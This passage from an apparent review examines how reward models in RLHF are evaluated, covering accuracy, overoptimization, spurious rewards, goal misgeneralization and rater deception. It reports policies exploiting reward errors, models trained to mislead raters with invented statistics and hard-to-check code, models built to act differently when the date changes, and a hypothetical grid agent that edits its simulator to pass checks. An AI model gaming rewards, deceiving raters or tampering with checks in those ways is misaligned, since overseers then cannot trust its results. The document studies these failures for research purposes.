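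The lead of the less accurate rewards was also temporary. With longer training, the intended reward levelled off sooner when models were trained on the less accurate rewards, and sometimes began to fall. Models trained on more accurate rewards usually reached a given level of intended reward with less drift from the starting policy. Because ArmoRM supplied both the labels and the final grades, the experiment doesn't show how people would have judged the outputs.

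The training method matters too. The main experiment used RLOO, which compares outputs sampled for the same prompt. GRPO, another common method, usually also divides each prompt's scores by their spread, which would undo most of the compression. Razin and colleagues tried GRPO with public reward models but not with the compressed one. An accurate reward can therefore fail in the way the theorem describes, but how often it does depends on how engineers normalize the scores.

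### One reward, several policies

The same researchers used four public reward models to train several language models. RM-Tulu-V2-8B produced the largest gain in intended reward of the four, 0.320, when used to train a version of Llama-3.2-1B that had only imitated good answers. It produced the smallest gain, 0.097, for the Instruct version, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B produced the largest gain for the Instruct version, 0.124, and a gain of 0.278 for the imitation-trained version.

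Other results make the reversal less certain. When the researchers repeated the comparison with GRPO, RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its lead on the first version, where all four gains were within the variation between runs. On the larger Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the four reward models produced gains between 0.091 and 0.099, also too close to rank. The best reward can depend on the policy, but in these tests the choice of reward model often made little difference.

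### RewardBench 2 and two uses of a reward model

Malik and colleagues tested far more reward models, and on tasks closer to what developers care about. Their benchmark, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts. For most of them, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent. They ran 113 reward models on the benchmark, then used each one to choose among 16 candidate answers to questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. A model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it chose.

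Accuracy should predict best-of-N results well, because best-of-N uses only the ranking. The two tests are also nearly the same task, since both involve picking one answer from a set, with four answers in one test and sixteen in the other.

In training, by contrast, benchmark accuracy could be used to rule out bad reward models but not to pick the best of the adequate ones. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model that had only imitated good answers, with 17 reward models and PPO, a standard policy gradient method. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained directly on similar comparisons, without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced weaker policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about the level of the directly trained version. The researchers reported the best checkpoint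 from each set of runs, which hides any later decline and probably narrows the differences between policies.

This plateau held only when the reward model and the policy had a common lineage. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which starts from the same Llama 3.1 8B Base as the Tulu policy but was trained differently after that. Some of the highest-scoring reward models on the benchmark often failed to improve the policy at all, and weakening the drift penalty did not close the gap. Results also dropped, though less, when the reward model was trained on comparisons from different kinds of prompts than those used in PPO.

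One explanation, based on Razin and colleagues' theorem, is that a reward model from another lineage may give nearly equal scores to the texts this policy writes. Another is that it ranks those texts less accurately than it ranks the benchmark's. Measuring the variance of its scores and its accuracy on the policy's own outputs would show which is right. Meanwhile, Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

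### Which pairs to measure accuracy on

Doubts about accuracy predate both papers. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data in which they had flipped different fractions of the labels. They used each model as the intended reward for the other nine, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they measured the share of the gain from training on the intended reward that the other model achieved. Accuracy correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO, and models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

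They also found that testing on the policy's own outputs didn't reliably help. The rank correlation for PPO rose from 0.61 on the benchmark's original responses to 0.65 on the policy's, but for best-of-N it fell from 0.75 to 0.64.

Razin and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. In their main experiment, the reward model trained without on-policy pairs had the highest off-policy accuracy of the five (0.762) and the lowest on-policy accuracy (0.587). They report that models with this profile trained policies poorly, and that the policies tended to exploit the models' errors. The results probably conflict because the two teams made their reward models differ in different ways. Flipping labels makes a reward model less accurate on all kinds of text, so almost any set of pairs will reveal the damage. Training on different sources of text makes a model accurate on some texts and inaccurate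 on others, so its measured accuracy depends heavily on the choice of pairs. Public reward models differ mainly in the second way, so on-policy accuracy is the safer measure for them.

In Wen, Lou and colleagues' tests, how well a reward model's accuracy predicted results depended more on the quality of the responses in the test pairs than on which model wrote them. For PPO, accuracy predicted results best when the pairs compared very good responses with middling ones. For best-of-N, pairs of middling and poor responses worked better. PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model has to judge accurately responses that are better than the starting policy usually writes.

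### Tests from 2026

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the variance theorem, describes another way a perfectly faithful reward can train slowly. Suppose 1 per cent of the policy's summaries are excellent and score 1, 30 per cent are passable and score 0.8, and the rest are bad and score −1. The average score is −0.44. If each group counts as one output, the push by the rate given earlier is 0.3 × 1.24, or 0.372, for the passable summary and 0.01 × 1.44, or about 0.014, for the excellent one. The policy therefore concentrates on the passable summary and can stay there arbitrarily long.

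If the reward model wrongly scores the passable summary −1, the average falls to −0.98. That summary is now slightly below average, so training makes it slightly less likely and the policy moves directly towards the excellent one. The error makes the reward model less accurate but speeds up training. Low variance doesn't explain the delay under the correct reward, because those scores are widely spread at the start.

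The same effect applies to partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a model to satisfy two constraints at once, such as beginning a response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the starting policy, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only full success could teach it both. Partial credit is better for the robot hand that almost never completes a grasp, because rewarding only full success would give it almost nothing to learn from.

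They also tested accuracy directly by training four language models with 13 reward models each. They tried a corrected version of accuracy that doesn't count a ranking mistake if the wrongly favoured output still scores below the policy's average, since training won't make that output more likely anyway. The correction usually improved predictions, but no version of accuracy reached a correlation of 0.4 with the gain in intended reward, and some correlations were negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gains much less well than accuracy on examples from the training prompts.

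Reward models that write out a verdict instead of producing a bare score show a similar gap. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares two kinds of judges on creative writing, those that reason before answering and those that don't. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size studied, but the judges that didn't reason often trained the better policy. In *R-Align* (2026), the accuracy of judges that write out verdicts on one benchmark correlated at only 0.37 with the results of training, while a score that also took their stated reasons into account correlated at 0.95. Campbell and Fiske's warning about restricted ranges applies here, because the judges' accuracies all lay between 73 and 76 per cent. Accuracy might have predicted the results of training much better if the set had included some bad judges.

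Other comparisons also find differences in training that don't show up in accuracy. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), reward models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters did about equally well on preference tests, but the larger one trained clearly better policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that benchmark scores follow reward model quality overall, but that a higher score doesn't necessarily lead to better results after RLHF. Good best-of-N results don't guarantee good training results either. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models performed similarly in best-of-N, but policies trained on two of them with PPO quickly got worse.

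Accuracy may predict best-of-N results well only on tasks with checkable answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of individual users. Its ranking of reward models correlated at only 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-N and 0.37 with their ranking after PPO. For two older datasets adapted to the same purpose, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

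In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues evaluate rewards without training runs. They build a series of policies, each better than the last, and check whether a candidate reward ranks them correctly. They tested the method on grid worlds and simulated control, and it assumes that the preferred examples come from an ideal expert. Even where that holds, the method measures only fidelity, so a reward that ranks the policies correctly but scores them almost equally would pass.

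### What accuracy contributes

An inaccurate reward model can be the easiest to optimize and still produce the smallest gain in intended reward. Of the four reward models that Razin and colleagues compared, the public model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and every policy raised its score the most. But its on-policy accuracy was the lowest, and training Pythia-1B on it raised intended reward by 0.108, against 0.148 to 0.176 for the others.

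The formula for RLHF's ideal end point shows how the two properties combine. As the drift penalty $\beta$ comes down from a very high value, the policy starts to move, and the average intended reward $r_G$ at first changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r_G]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}(r_G, r) = \rho\,\sigma_G\,\sigma_r$$

Here $\rho$, which measures fidelity, is the correlation between the intended and training rewards over the policy's own outputs, and $\sigma_G$ and $\sigma_r$ are their standard deviations. For the three summaries, the flat reward has a correlation of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.008, while the steep reward has a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.82. The steep reward therefore raises the intended reward 50 times as fast at the start. If the correlation is negative, a larger $\sigma_r$ lowers the intended reward faster.

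Best-of-N therefore requires only accuracy. In RLHF, a reward model has to rank the policy's likely outputs well enough for $\rho$ to be clearly positive, and it has to be right about the best of them, because training will make those common. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores or how often the policy writes the outputs that the reward model can tell apart. Accuracy on a fixed benchmark also doesn't show whether the ranking holds for this policy's outputs.

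*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) uses a similar covariance as a practical check for developers who want to replace one reward model with another. The developers sample about 16 responses from the current policy for each of a few hundred prompts and score them with both reward models, using the same scale as in training. They then compute the covariance between the change in score and each behaviour of interest, such as length, and do the same for any available measure of quality. The sign of each covariance predicts the direction in which the policy will move. The forecast can fail once the policy has drifted far, so developers repeat the measurement on new samples during training.

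The website could run this check on its summarizer, using careful readers' grades as the measure of quality. If the covariance were near zero, training would be unlikely to improve the summaries much at first, but the site couldn't tell from the covariance alone whether the scores were wrong or merely too close together. To find out, it would have to report the correlation and the spread separately.

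## Whether success in training shows that the objective was right

An accurate reward can train a policy poorly. Improvement in training also doesn't show that the reward is accurate, though developers keep rewards for that reason. In the three-summary example, the steep reward raised the intended reward quickly at first despite its ranking mistake. The final result of such a run depends on how long training continues.

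### Overoptimization

Researchers had often seen the training reward rise while the intended reward fell, but few had measured this carefully, because each measurement of the intended reward needs many new human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to represent the intended reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one.

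For best-of-N, the drift from the starting policy has an exact formula, $\mathrm{KL} = \ln N - (N-1)/N$. Writing $d$ for its square root, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in intended reward follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

Here $a$ sets how fast the intended reward rises at first, and $b$ sets how quickly the reward model's errors catch up. With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the curve looks like this:

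| Drift $d$ | Candidates $N$ | Gain in intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

A gain of 0.75 measured on a website wouldn't show whether the policy was picking from 6 summaries or from 22,000. More optimization would improve the first policy and worsen the second. Both beat the starting policy, so both would pass a before-and-after test.

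Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with N up to 1,000, and it accurately predicted the results of a later test with N up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they fitted a different curve, $d\,(a - b \ln d)$, and found that training needs much more drift than best-of-N for the same gain. The same amount of drift can therefore be safe with one method and harmful with another.

They also explain why ordinary noise can't account for the fall. Suppose the training reward equals the intended reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then the share of any gain in training reward that is real is

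$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{intended})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{intended}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the variances are equal, half of every gain is real. The policy improves less than its score suggests, but more optimization never makes it worse. True performance declines only if there is another cause, such as errors that are much larger on the unusual outputs that strong optimization finds.

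### Measurements from 2026

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models to see how the peak depends on the amount of data. Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons help, but no neat rule. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard and trained smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Their theory puts a ceiling on the gain:

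$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the intended reward, $K$ the permitted drift, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The first term in the minimum reproduces the early rise that Gao and colleagues saw. The second means that once $K$ passes roughly $\ln(pM)$, further drift cannot buy anything, because the comparisons hold no more information to exploit.

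Adding data raises this ceiling slowly. If the peak gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40 per cent. The square-root rule fits the measured peaks very well ($R^2 = 0.992$ for the smallest model). Plain $\ln M$ fits almost as well for that model, at 0.990, but the square root's advantage is clearer for the larger models. These results come from best-of-N and from reweighting existing samples, so the rule still needs testing on policies that are being trained.

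In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies on a kind of reward now common for open-ended tasks. A judge model checks each response against a rubric, a list of criteria for that prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A cheap model served as the judge in training. Every 20 steps, both this model and a stronger one from another developer graded the same answers to new medical questions. Both scores rose for 240 steps. Then the stronger judge's score fell from its peak of 31.2 per cent to an average of 28.2 over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points. During those late steps, the policies received 95 to 98 per cent of the available reward on their training prompts.

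The stronger judge can make mistakes, but as Yang and colleagues point out, a fixed bias would shift its whole curve up or down and could not make one curve fall while the other rises. A judge whose errors change with the policy could do that, so they also looked at the outputs, which had become more uniform and template-like.

The intended reward doesn't always rise at first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's accuracy on 84 held-out cases fell from 50 per cent after 15 of a planned 476 training steps to 33 per cent after 45, while its training reward rose. On a larger test of 320 cases, the finished model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. It also cited more, wrote longer answers and used more legal jargon than before. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes several patterns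 the intended reward can follow, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery.

The problem also occurs without a reward model. Some methods train the policy directly on comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues reported for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for the intended reward.

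### A small average error and a large loss

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that checking the reward model's error before training is a less reliable way to rule all this out than it seems.

Suppose some policy has high regret, and the data distribution used to train the reward model puts a total probability of less than $\epsilon$ on everything that policy does. Then there is a reward model that makes this bad policy optimal, even though its average error on the data distribution is below $\epsilon$ as a fraction of the reward's range. This reward model matches the intended reward everywhere except on the bad policy's outputs, which it gives the maximum score. Those outputs are rare in the data, so the errors on them barely affect the average.

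Better data can't always fix this. If there are more than $1/\epsilon$ bad policies whose outputs never overlap, any data set must give at least one of them less than $\epsilon$ of its probability, and there are an enormous number of ways to write a bad summary. Fluri and colleagues prove that when the data cover every possibility, a small enough error guarantees low regret. But the error required shrinks with the probability of the least likely possibility, which for text is close to zero. They also show that a drift penalty does not remove the problem in general.

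*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy model that shows the size of the effect. In a version adapted to the website, the summarizer writes faithful summaries 99 per cent of the time and otherwise invents something, such as an apology from the landlord. The intended reward is 0 for a faithful summary and −1 for an invented one, but the reward model gives the invented one +1. The reward model misranks only about 2 in 100 random pairs from the starting policy, which would be an excellent benchmark result. Yet at $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal end point of RLHF multiplies the odds of an invented summary by about 22,000, which raises inventions from 1 per cent of the output to 99.6 per cent.

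The damage depends on how large the false lead is compared with $\beta$. In a three-output example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the worst output has a false lead of only 0.02 over the best. At $\beta = 0.1$, this lead multiplies the odds of the worst output relative to the best by 1.22, and the drift penalty keeps the mistake small. At $\beta = 0.001$, the factor is nearly 500 million.

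Dandapanthula and colleagues also bound the loss. Let $J$ be the intended reward minus the drift penalty, $\pi_G$ the ideal policy for the intended reward $r_G$, and $\pi_r$ the ideal policy for the training reward $r$. Then

$$J(\pi_G) - J(\pi_r) \;\le\; \frac{C}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\rho}\big[r_G(y) - r(y)\big]$$

The variance is the reward model's error on the distribution $\rho$ from which the developers draw outputs for labelling. The coverage factor $C$ is the largest factor by which training on either reward, or a blend of the two, could increase an output's probability relative to $\rho$. In the summary example, the error is 0.04 and $C$ is about 100, so the bound is about 20. The actual loss is about 1.5, so the bound is loose, but some dependence on coverage is unavoidable. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that for every learning method, there is an intended reward,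 consistent with a small average error, under which its regret must grow with the square root of coverage times error.

It therefore matters which outputs the experts label. Suppose the 1 per cent of inventions consists of 1,000 different ones, and each expert label corrects only the summary it is attached to. By Dandapanthula and colleagues' theorem, even with 180,000 labels on the starting policy's ordinary output, the trained policy would still, with 95 per cent probability, invent at least 70 per cent of the time. About 20,000 labels would correct every invention if the developers chose the outputs to label from a distribution built to include whatever training might make common. Real reward models generalize from one label to similar texts, so they should need fewer labels. But in the researchers' experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, the policy still exploited the judge when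 the labels were on ordinary outputs, and did so less when they came from the wider distribution.

### Better scores from worthless rewards

In the examples so far, a bad reward made the policy worse, but a policy can also improve despite a bad reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialized in mathematics, with rewards computed by a program. They replaced the usual check for a correct answer with progressively worse ones. Before this training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

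| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | it matches the right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches a wrong answer that was the most common | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts something in an answer box | 13.8 |

No policy can raise the random reward, because every answer earns 0.5 on average. Its optimizability and semantic fidelity are both zero, yet the model trained on it still improved almost three-quarters as much as it did with the correct reward.

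Results differed for other model families. OLMo2-7B improved only with the correct reward, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct only with rewards that carried some information about correctness. Even Qwen's gains were smaller on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems are newer than the model's training data. The correct reward clearly did better there than the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

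Shao and colleagues argue that training brought out something the model could already do. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it had no way to run it. Those answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, and the rest 28 per cent. Every worthless reward raised the share of answers with code to around 90 per cent or more. When the researchers made the model begin each answer with a sentence proposing to use Python, its score rose by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. Code isn't the whole explanation, because the incorrect reward still raised the score on MATH-500 when the researchers gave no reward to answers containing Python.

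A random reward can push a model in a consistent direction because GRPO, the training method, clips each update, which limits how far a token's probability can move relative to its current value. With a typical limit of 20 per cent, a token at 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2 per cent, while a token at 90 per cent can rise to 100. On balance, this favours whatever the model already tends to write. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, training with random rewards improved the model in some runs and made it worse in others.

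Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed another explanation, that Qwen's training data had included the test problems. Given the first 60 per cent of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 per cent of the time, and it gave the right answer to 53.6 per cent of these unfinished problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a benchmark released after Qwen, Qwen's completion rate was zero. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems and repeated the training. The correct reward steadily improved the model, the random reward gave no reliable improvement, and an inverted reward quickly made the model worse. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model getting used to the chat format, since before any training it scored far better without that format.

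Contamination may not explain all the gains from spurious rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that these rewards can also improve results on uncontaminated tests, and that making a model more confident, as clipping does, isn't enough to improve it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the effect to memorization and traces it to particular layers of Qwen. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two starting models changed by different amounts after training on identical outputs with identical random rewards. These papers differ on whether training brings out an existing skill or a memorized answer, but in all of them the improvement depends heavily on the starting model. Shao and colleagues also warn, in the February 2026 revision of their paper, that such gains may not reflect real improvements in capability.

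A developer who claims that a reward improved a policy needs a control, much as a drug trial needs a placebo. On MATH-500, Qwen scored 7.7 points higher after training with the correct reward than with a reward assigned by coin toss, and only that difference is evidence of what the correct reward contributed. It is a rough estimate, because the two rewards may work in different ways. With the correct reward, Qwen's use of code first rose and then fell as it got better at reasoning in words, which didn't happen with the coin toss or the other worthless rewards.

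Policies can succeed even when their rewards are inaccurate. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40 per cent of questions were flipped, against 75.9 per cent when none were. Whether the policy can exploit an error matters more. In one controlled study, accuracy fell from 85.6 per cent to 0.6 per cent when the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing "python". In another, a language model judged the answers, and 5 of 10 otherwise identical training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A developer who had tried only one of the other five would have concluded that the judge was sound.

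### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A policy can also go wrong even when the reward is correct. CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right, against a wall, and became good at getting there. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents could still dodge enemies, but they tended to miss the coin and run to the end of the level.

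This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward gave the agent no reason to learn one rather than the other. Measuring the distance between the training reward and the intended reward can't reveal the problem, because they are the same function.

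*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language model trained on multiple-choice questions where the right answer was always option A. Every training example was factually correct, but the model learned to choose by position. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a version that would be harder to notice. Suppose a model learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. The model may learn to recognize correct code or to predict what the engineer would say. These two methods give different answers only on code that would fool the engineer.

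One can object that this is a fault in the objective. A programmer wrote the CoinRun reward, so it has a definite value wherever the coin is, but a set of labels gives no score for questions it doesn't cover. It is therefore debatable whether "the answer is A" was ever a correct objective for other questions. The distinction still helps developers decide what to repair when something goes wrong. If the training reward gives the bad behaviour a low score, the reward is right and the policy has learned something else, so the developers need more varied training situations. If it gives the bad behaviour a high score, they need to fix the reward.

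### The case for judging by results

Someone who judges a reward by the policy it trains can accept all of this and reply that better testing would have caught nearly every failure above. Moving the coin revealed the CoinRun agents' failure, and testing on new arithmetic problems revealed the random reward's. Yang and colleagues used a second judge to find where their medical model peaked.

The remedies often take little effort, too. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. For overoptimization, a developer can stop training when the intended reward peaks. Yang and colleagues' remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, which raised the late scores on science questions by up to 7 points. But on medical questions it raised the best score reached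 at any time only from 31.2 per cent to at most 31.5, so stopping at step 240 would have done about as well. Gao and colleagues similarly found that a drift penalty affected the intended reward in much the same way as stopping early.

Some theory also supports limiting optimization. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies highly skilled agents that pursue a fixed reward for outcomes. Under its assumptions, a reward that is safe to maximize must contain at least a certain amount of information about the intended one. That amount grows as any particular outcome becomes harder to bring about, because the designers then have to specify many fallback outcomes. For example, suppose rewards run from −1 to 1 and the designers need an average of at least 0.5, while maximizing an arbitrary reward would give about 0.01. If a skilled agent could achieve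 any given outcome only one time in a million, the designers would need about 2.3 million bits. A human comparison carries at most one bit, so Stiennon and colleagues' 64,832 comparisons would fall far short.

The calculation assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about another, which is clearly false for reward models built from a language model. Marklund and colleagues argue that a more realistic form of generalization would not help enough, but they prove this only for a simplified case. They also prove that for any amount of information, however small, some reward containing that much will give better results than acting without information if it is optimized to some moderate level, but the theorem doesn't specify that level.

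### What testing and early stopping miss

A developer can stop at the peak only if they can see it. Yang and colleagues could see it because they had a second judge that cost 20 times as much as the training judge and did not share its weaknesses. If the second judge does share those weaknesses, its scores may keep rising with the training judge's. Frequent checking also introduces bias. Picking the best of 30 checkpoints by their held-out score is a form of best-of-N selection on that score, so the chosen checkpoint's score will be somewhat too high.

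Ordinary sampling also misses rare failures. A tester needs about 30,000 outputs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000. If the reward model scores that failure highly, a few more rounds of training could make it common, even after a test that found nothing. Early stopping protects only the policy that the developer stopped at, and the team loses that protection if it reuses the reward with a stronger model or a longer run because it worked the first time.

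Held-out environments catch goal misgeneralization only when they distinguish between goals that training did not. In CoinRun, the researchers knew to move the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) identifies the dangerous case as one where situations that distinguish the goals are almost absent from training but make up most of deployment. If the tests come from the same source as the training tasks, these situations will be almost absent from the tests too. Some differences are hard to create in advance. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built language models that earn high rewards in training and then behave differently when the range of tasks changes or the context shows that time has passed. Testers can imitate a later date, but only if they suspect that the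 date matters.

A capable agent may also interfere with the test. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing regular simulations. It reduces outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger most shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. Every result the operators planned to check would improve until the grid failed.

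## Whether human approval tracks correctness

When developers can't trust an automatic check, they usually ask people to judge the output. For much of what language models write, this is the last test before release. Reviewers can catch a policy that has exploited its training reward only if the policy hasn't also become better at appearing correct. Wen et al. (ICLR 2025) tested this by measuring training reward, human approval and correctness separately.

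### Two tasks with known answers

In the reading task, a model received a question about a passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer to each question. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program. The program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

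Wen and colleagues trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model that imitated people's judgements of arguments about such passages and once with one that imitated the general preferences of Chatbot Arena voters. For programming they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they first studied how their raters checked programs. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest benchmark tests for their problem.

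They then had people judge outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The raters didn't know which version of the model produced each output, and they earned more for judging correctly, up to $9 for a single program.

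In the table, false approvals are the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False approvals, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
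| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the reward model made for the reading task, the raters ended up wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, worse than a coin toss. They were probably rejecting more right answers as well as approving more wrong ones. If about half of the answers were wrong, the extra false approvals alone would have raised overall approval by 12 points, but it rose by only 6.

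Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors either. Raters used their full three minutes on the reading task with both models. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. In each setting, between 71 and 90 per cent of raters made more errors on the trained model's outputs, so the result isn't due to a few gullible people.

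Training had made the outputs harder to judge. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained one invented statistics that raters found authoritative, and it no longer switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so raters had to rely on tests instead of following the logic. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's passed 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests and the starting model's passed 58.3 per cent. The trained model's program still passed every test the rater wrote, whereas the starting model's was clear enough for the rater to spot the mistake.

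In the programming task, the raters' verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the training reward (passing two easy tests), at 0.49 with correctness (passing all the tests), and at 0.63 with one another. If 0.63 is the raters' reliability and the automatic scores have no random error, Spearman's correction gives 0.59/√0.63, or 0.74, for the training reward and 0.49/√0.63, or 0.62, for correctness. The raters' shared judgment therefore followed the training reward more closely than it followed correctness.

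Training on that reward may have pleased the raters because Wen and colleagues built it to resemble them, but every RLHF reward model is meant to resemble its raters. In a control that trained the models directly on correctness, correctness improved, and the models' wrong outputs misled people much less often.

### What the models could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to extend this work and first reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They found the same pattern, with training reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But each of their trained models gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. Wen and colleagues' published starting model already chose B for 88.5 per cent of questions.

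Chandna and colleagues found a likely cause in the code, which cut each story off after about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to determine the answer. In 86 to 88 per cent of cases, GPT-4o's answer was no. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, without any of the story, so its score could reflect little except how convincing the argument sounded.

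This leaves correctness little room to improve. If 14 per cent of questions were answerable, a policy that got all of those right and guessed the rest would score 0.14 + 0.86/2, or 57 per cent. The starting model already scored about 52 per cent. Campbell and Fiske's warning about restricted ranges applies here too. Correctness could hardly rise, so the fact that it stayed flat is weak evidence that training favours persuasion over accuracy.

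Chandna and colleagues then gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent over training, and the training reward rose with it.

To find out which change mattered, they kept the new model and the reasoning step but cut the text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the earlier gain came from restoring the missing text. But the reward hacking, which they define as training reward rising while accuracy falls, did not return. This contradicts their summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. The newer model or the reasoning step must have been enough to prevent reward hacking even with the text missing, but they didn't test which.

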